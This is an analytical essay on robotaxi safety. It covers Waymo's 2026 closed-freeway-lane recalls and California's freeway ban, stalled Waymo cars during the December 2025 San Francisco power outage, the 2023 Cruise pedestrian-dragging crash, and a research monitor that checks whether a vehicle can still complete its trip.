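The closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three robotaxis drove into a construction closure marked by cones on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

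According to Rivers, the next incident happened a day later on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, when a robotaxi tried to overtake a California Highway Patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, for example so a crew can clear debris. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

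On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from its freeways. The restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*.

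Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Rivers reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Press reports in November also gave a figure of 3,871, which comes from the June filing.

### Where the failure may lie

In the June filing, Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise a closure is a problem with observing or deciding, while entering a recognised closure to avoid something else is a problem with the car's response. The filing's wording doesn't show which fault caused which event, so the last column of the table is an inference.

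| Event | Expectation that failed | Visible evidence | Step that may have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April | The ramp and the lanes beyond it are open | Ramp closure signs | Observe or decide |
| Bay Area, 18 May | The adjacent lane is open | Cones | Observe, decide or respond |
| US 101, 9 November | The lane is open | Cones | Observe, decide or respond |
| Interstate 280, November | A car may pass slower traffic if there is room | Patrol cars weaving across the lanes | Decide or respond |

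The May cars drove between the cones, which suggests that their sensors had detected the individual cones. If so, the software either missed that the cones formed a boundary or gave the boundary too little weight. The robotaxi on Interstate 280 probably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get around them. In Phoenix, the cars had to read signs, and Waymo writes only that the cars "did not recognize" them.

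Other recalls show that Waymo's cars can observe a hazard correctly and still respond badly. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

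The second November recall concerns a similar fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A signal to stop remains in force when the officer is out of sight, so a monitor for this rule would have to store the last instruction and keep the car stationary until it detected a new one.

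### An empty lane passes the distance check

A monitor for safe following distance would not have kept the cars out of an empty closed lane. At 30 m/s on a dry road, a car needs 95 m to react and stop behind a stationary vehicle. If the closed lane is clear for 300 m, the car has more than three times the distance it needs, so the monitor raises no alarm.

By this measure, the closed lane is better than the crowded one beside it, so software that gave too much weight to keeping away from other vehicles could steer a car into the closed lane. That would fit Waymo's description of the fault, but the filing doesn't specify which hazards the cars were avoiding.

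The monitors from the earlier research would mostly have missed the closed lanes too. Road workers on foot would seldom exceed an assumed top speed for obstacles. A safety zone like the parcel van's stays clear until somebody steps into it. The checks on Autoware's controller would pass even if the planned path ran through a row of cones.

A closed freeway lane can contain people on foot, parked lorries and equipment, which an automated car's design may not account for on a freeway. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a lorry 40 m ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², it reaches the worker at about 88 km/h. It could have stopped in time only if it had been travelling at about 69 km/h or less.

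The workers, too, assume that drivers will respect the closure. Hogan describes the danger of a robotaxi on a road that workers or police believe is effectively closed. They may not be watching for traffic, so safety can't depend on them getting out of the car's way.

### Writing the missing assumption down

It is not publicly known whether Waymo had a separate monitor for closed lanes. The June update was meant to "improve" the recognition of construction zones, so the software could presumably already recognise them to some extent. To build an independent check, an engineer would first have to define "the lane is open" in terms of something a car could measure.

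For cones, the rule could be that the planned path must not cross the line between two neighbouring cones. An ordinary obstacle detector would find a clear path between cones 15 m apart, because a car fits easily between them. The monitor would have to join the cones into a boundary, even if one had fallen over. It would also need exceptions for cones a crew had left behind and for officers directing traffic across the line.

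The surrounding traffic is another clue. An empty lane beside a long queue may be closed, but it may also be a carpool lane, reserved for cars with several occupants. A car that stopped for every such lane would cause other problems.

Road authorities can provide information that the car's sensors can't. With a list of planned closures, the operator can route cars around them before the cars reach the first cone. But the list has to be complete and up to date, and it can't include a traffic break that the police start without advance notice.

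None of these clues is reliable enough to justify a sudden stop on a freeway, but they could justify slowing down, because a false alarm would then cause only a short delay. In the example with the worker, slowing from 108 to 69 km/h avoids a collision that would otherwise be serious.

### Why the June remedy did not prevent the November events

Waymo described the remedy in more detail when it amended the June filing on 2 July. Its parts correspond fairly well to the steps of observing, deciding and responding:

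- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives construction zones more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo identifies planned zones better in advance, and remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered one.

The design seems sensible because it has several chances to prevent or limit an error. But the third measure depends on the first, because a car won't slow down for a construction zone unless it detects that it may be in one. The improved response to emergency vehicles also depends on that detection, so it may not have applied to the traffic break on Interstate 280. Waymo didn't include any test results in the filing, so outsiders can't judge how much each measure improved.

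Waymo has not publicly explained why the remedy failed. The November recall may cover a broader problem, since crews and police also close lanes for reasons other than construction. But this can't explain the three cars on US 101, which drove past cones into an active construction zone much as the cars in May had. Some of the cars may have had the sixth-generation system, which the June recall didn't cover. Wilkins reports that both generations were involved in the autumn incidents, so this could be only part of the explanation. A later software release may also have undone some of the improvement.

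Rivers and Wilkins mention no closed-lane incidents in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October, then eight in just over five weeks. At the later rate, there would have been about 21 incidents in the first 14 weeks. If the list is complete, something probably changed around the end of September, such as the software, the number of freeway trips or the amount of roadworks. But the recall may not cover earlier incidents, in which case their absence from the list is not evidence of a change.

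After the June recall, Koopman had already argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo tried quick fixes for flooded roads, school buses and construction zones, kept driving, and in each case had to issue a recall when the problem came back. He also doubted that any company can track every road hazard in real time. The recalls followed prominent news stories, but he acknowledged that this didn't prove publicity had caused them.

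The autumn events strengthen his case because they happened after a formal recall and a completed update, rather than after a quick fix. The school-bus problem also returned. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles, and that most of the illegal passes of school buses happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

Waymo's safety committee works somewhat like a monitor for the whole fleet, and it has a detection delay too. In April, the committee held its review nine days after the first event, and in May it met the next day. In the autumn, 36 days passed between the first listed incident and the 6 November update, although Waymo may not have learned of that incident immediately. A delay matters more for a fleet than for a single driver because all the cars run nearly the same software. In the June filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled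 vehicles had the defect, and on 18 May seven of them made the same mistake.

### Taking freeways out of the operating conditions

Waymo has used both a software update, which is meant to make the cars handle closed lanes correctly, and a freeway restriction, which narrows the operational design domain (ODD) so that the cars don't encounter closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that the restriction is the only remedy for closed lanes so far, and that Waymo is working on a permanent one.

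A narrower ODD helps only if the car can detect its boundary. Defining the ODD as "freeways, except closed lanes" would not help a car that can't detect closed lanes, because it couldn't detect when it was about to leave the ODD. The April measures had a similar weakness if, as Koopman assumes, they relied on lists of planned closures. Excluding freeways altogether is much easier to enforce, because a car can check the road type on its map before choosing a route.

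This means Waymo loses the faster routes in all five areas, even on the many days when no lane is closed. The original problem also remains on city streets, where crews close lanes and officers direct traffic too, but the cars usually drive more slowly there, so they have more time to react.

The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. These tests can measure how often the specialist has to intervene at a closure. If the cars encounter enough closures, the tests would be more informative than another period without reported incidents.

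### No collisions and an "imminent hazard"

Waymo emphasises that nobody reported a collision or injury in the closed-lane events. It calls the November recalls voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". NHTSA didn't order them, but US law requires a manufacturer to file a report once it determines that a safety defect exists.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. It noted that they had done so again after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

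The June and November recalls list 24 closed-lane events in total, too few to show that such events are safe. If one in twenty led to a collision and the events were independent, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no collisions in 24 events. Waymo's record so far therefore doesn't contradict the DMV's judgement.

Waymo's overall crash record is much better evidence about ordinary driving than about closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers, the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But such lanes make up a tiny part of Waymo's driving, and the company began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. A car that speeds through a construction zone without crashing slightly improves the crash rate, because its miles still count.

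Human drivers also enter closed lanes, so a fair comparison would need the rate at which they do. Neither Waymo nor the DMV gave that rate in their public statements. Even if robotaxis entered closed lanes less often, the DMV would have reason to act on a known fault that a whole fleet shares, particularly when the people most at risk are road workers who didn't choose to ride in a robotaxi.

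## When stopping is itself a hazard: San Francisco in 2025 and Cruise in 2023

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, but in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 they caused trouble by standing still. That day is also relevant to most of the research systems, because they respond to an alarm by stopping.

### A power cut in San Francisco

A fire at a substation cut the power. According to Smart Cities Dive, the outage affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, nearly a third of the city. Many traffic lights went dark.

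Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a junction where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker for confirmation and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks in its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. During the 2025 San Francisco outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions in already heavy traffic.

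Waymo (2026) gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. San Francisco's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers as well. Together, these sources give the following timeline:

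| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks, and dispatchers start calling Waymo's emergency hotline |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
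| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking or recall of its cars |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

The reports peaked after the suspension because cancelling new rides doesn't move a car already stuck at a junction. Waymo resumed service the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car counted as unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage doesn't reflect how long the cars were stopped, since it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to the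 county transportation authority, SFCTA.

The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The calls totaled two and a half hours, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA concedes it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage, but it also believes its staff were too busy to record every incident.

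### When many cars request help at once

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how the backlog could arise. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars at the March hearing.

Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. Together the workers can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car makes one request every four hours, independently of the other cars. The workers then receive about three requests a minute, and a car almost never has to wait.

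In a power cut, cars across the area encounter dark signals. Suppose each car now makes a request every 20 minutes. The fleet makes 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the workers can answer, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. If requests kept arriving at that rate, the wait would grow without limit, and a request made after half an hour would wait another half hour for an answer.

In a real fleet the growth slows down, but only because a car that is waiting makes no further requests. The next table takes this into account:

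| Time since the lights went dark | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88 | 4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 253 | 13 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 380 | 19 minutes |
| Eventually | 400 | 20 minutes |

The queue stops growing once half the fleet is stuck, because the other 400 cars make requests only as fast as the workers can answer them. Twice as many workers could roughly keep up, but they would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

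The confirmation procedure therefore relied on its own environment assumption, that requests from different cars are rare and mostly unrelated. This is reasonable when a single signal breaks down, but false during a power cut, which affects every car in the area at once.

The procedure also assumes a working mobile network. A Waymo spokesperson first said that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to a San Francisco Standard article that LightSource reposted. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests. If the network did fail in places, extra staff would not have helped the cars there.

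Waymo could have detected the surge in requests by counting them across the fleet, which no single car could do. In the example, the rate jumps from 3 to 40 a minute. Waymo says it has since set up an alert for such surges. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there make fewer requests. Marking the region is probably more effective than the alert, because one human decision replaces hundreds. But cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check, and Waymo's filing includes no figures on how safely they do that.

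### What regulators have done since

The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report immobilised vehicles.

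These rules address much of what went wrong in December, although the outage did not prompt all of them. The emergency zones, for example, come from a 2024 state law. The queueing problem also affects the 30-second limit, because calls from dispatchers surge in the same emergencies as requests from cars. A company that staffs its hotline for an average day will miss the limit during those emergencies.

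In May, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures in major disruptions, and in August it approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the December outage. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff replied that safe operation on public roads was the DMV's responsibility. San Francisco had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, instead covers matters such as permits and airports, and its findings of fact do not mention the outage. The public explanation of the stops therefore still comes mainly from Waymo.

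Waymo's cars have blocked streets again since then. Idling cars ran out of charge in the traffic jams after the Fourth of July fireworks and obstructed traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). In a letter quoted in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie cites reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews "did not work as designed". In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

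### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco in 2025, Waymo's cars waited too long for remote staff. Two years earlier, a car from Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), caused a serious injury there because it didn't wait.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then set off again and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived. Cruise says it hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Exponent's technical findings are unfavourable enough to Cruise that bias in them seems a small concern.

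Before the first collision, the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car's software then failed to detect where the woman was, and misidentified both the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own position. As a result, it classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop.

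Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, describes what followed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024):

1. The car came to a stop after the impact.
2. About 0.05 seconds later it began to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).
3. Its wheels slipped because her body was obstructing the car. The software did not recognise the cause, but the slip triggered a failure response, and the car slowed gradually to a halt.

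Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Koopman adds in a longer analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), that remote staff connected only after the manoeuvre had begun.

Passive safety would not have prevented the dragging, because it requires only that a vehicle be at rest when a collision occurs and doesn't restrict what the vehicle does 0.05 seconds later.

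The car had evidence that something was wrong. Part of the woman's legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, and the wheels were slipping on an ordinary street. A monitor could have used an even simpler rule that keeps the car stopped after any collision until the software has located every pedestrian it was tracking just before the impact. This rule doesn't require the car to classify the collision correctly. Since the software had lost track of the woman, the rule would probably have kept the car still.

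Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the car "would have remained stationary" with its updated software. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

### What a safe stop assumes

Why did Cruise want its cars to pull over at all? Koopman found no reason in the redacted report beyond the aim of reaching a "minimal risk condition", the stable, usually stopped state in which a vehicle ends a trip it can't continue. The California Code of Regulations calls it "a low-risk operating condition". Whether a particular stop is low-risk depends on several assumptions:

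| Assumption | Case in which it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody urgently needs the space | A stopped Waymo car delays an ambulance by 40 minutes |
| Other drivers can see the car and avoid it | A car stops in a fast freeway lane |
| The car can move to a better place without hurting anyone | The Cruise car pulls over with a woman underneath |
| The car can leave again when necessary | Waymo cars run out of charge in a traffic jam |

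The second and third assumptions can require opposite responses. The car has to move out of the lane to protect itself and others from approaching traffic, but moving is dangerous if somebody is lying under it. Cruise's software prioritised clearing the lane because of a wrong classification.

The assumptions also need different kinds of evidence. A car can check the road type on its map and the charge left in its battery. It can't detect an ambulance that is still several streets away, but a dispatcher can tell the company where the ambulance is going. A person under the car is hard to detect with sensors designed to monitor the road, so the software has to rely on what it recorded before the impact.

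### Should a car stop by default?

Autonomous cars generally stop and request help when they are unsure what to do, as Koopman told Fortune (2025). Stopping is a sensible default because a car can do it even if it has lost part of its perception or can't plan a route. It is also simple enough to verify, as the delivery robot's proof showed, and a collision with a stationary car is usually less severe than one with a moving car. In the Cruise crash, remaining stationary would have prevented the dragging. Koopman described the December outage as an "operational management failure" by Waymo and did not think the cars' software had failed, which suggests that the default was reasonable.

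The main objection is that a stopped car can transfer the risk to other people. The patient waiting for the ambulance had nothing to do with Waymo. This harm is easy to overlook because a delayed ambulance doesn't appear in a company's crash statistics.

The objection becomes stronger as fleets grow, because the events that stop many cars at once also create more emergencies. On the day of the outage, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, Koopman called the outage "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". An earthquake could be much worse, and SFMTA warns of fires from broken gas pipes and of cars blocking evacuation routes.

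Keeping robotaxis off the streets during major events would avoid some of this. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that this might work for a while but not permanently, because people such as hospital staff still have to get to work. It also wouldn't help with a power cut, because the cars are already on the road when it begins.

Both sides have a point, because braking and remaining stopped are separate decisions. There is a strong case for braking, since the car has little information in the first seconds and a wrong movement can be fatal. Whether it should remain stopped depends on what happened. After contact with a person, the car should stay where it is until a human has checked the scene. At a dark signal, no collision has happened yet, and the harm from waiting grows every minute.

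One compromise is to limit how long cars wait for an answer at dark signals. Suppose the cars in the earlier example waited at most two minutes and then crossed as they would at a four-way stop. About 73 cars would be waiting at any time, instead of 400, but nearly half of the crossings would happen without confirmation. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often remote workers prevent a mistake, which Waymo could estimate from how often the workers tell a car at a dark signal not to proceed.

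Simulated emergencies could show whether remote staff would be overloaded in a real one. Smart Cities Dive reports that Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and a co-author propose that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in such exercises. San Francisco proposes something similar, with requirements that increase with fleet size. An exercise would have to include many cars requesting help at once, because a test with one stalled car would reveal little about the queue for remote help.

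### Checking whether the trip can still succeed

Safety monitors usually evaluate only whether a vehicle is about to crash or leave the road. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, also check whether it can still complete its trip. They define a mission by the checkpoints the vehicle must pass, its destination, the regions it must avoid and a remaining budget, such as fuel. Before the vehicle carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if every predicted state lies in

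*A* = *S*ₚ ∩ *S*ₘ

Here *S*ₚ is the set of states in which the vehicle drives safely, with enough distance from other vehicles and the road edge. *S*ₘ is the set of states from which it can still complete the mission, and ∩ means both conditions must hold. If the monitor rejects a command, the vehicle slows down and keeps following its lane, which is milder than a safe stop.

The researchers tested this in a simple motorway simulator with deliberately faulty commands, for example to skip a checkpoint or enter a forbidden region. They ran each method 108 times. One comparison method was Simplex, an established design in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a more complex one when safety is threatened.

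| Method | Missions completed | Detection rate for infeasible missions |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% |

The monitor in the third row detected many of the problems and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, but the vehicle completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. According to Tsai and Hariri, the monitor often intervened too late. Predicting only one or two steps ahead caused a similar problem, while predicting four steps ahead gave nearly the full benefit.

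The new method failed to save the mission in 30 runs, although the vehicle had switched to the fallback in all of them. In 24 of the 30, the vehicle also violated a driving-safety limit, even though the fallback is supposed to preserve driving safety. Traffic was dense in 21. Tsai and Hariri attribute the remaining failures mainly to limited recovery rather than detection, which is fair, although the monitor detected the problem late or not at all in nine of them.

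The evidence on unnecessary interventions is limited. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of the good commands, and the vehicle completed between 67% and 100% of its missions, with no clear pattern. The completion rates are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six runs per setting.

The framework could detect that a car waiting at a dark junction will soon be unable to finish its trip. But it considers only the car's own mission, so a trip would count as a success even if the car blocked an ambulance before reaching its destination. Engineers could partly correct this by adding an emergency zone to the forbidden regions as soon as officials announce it. A car already inside the zone would then need a fallback that can drive it out, not just slow it down in its lane.
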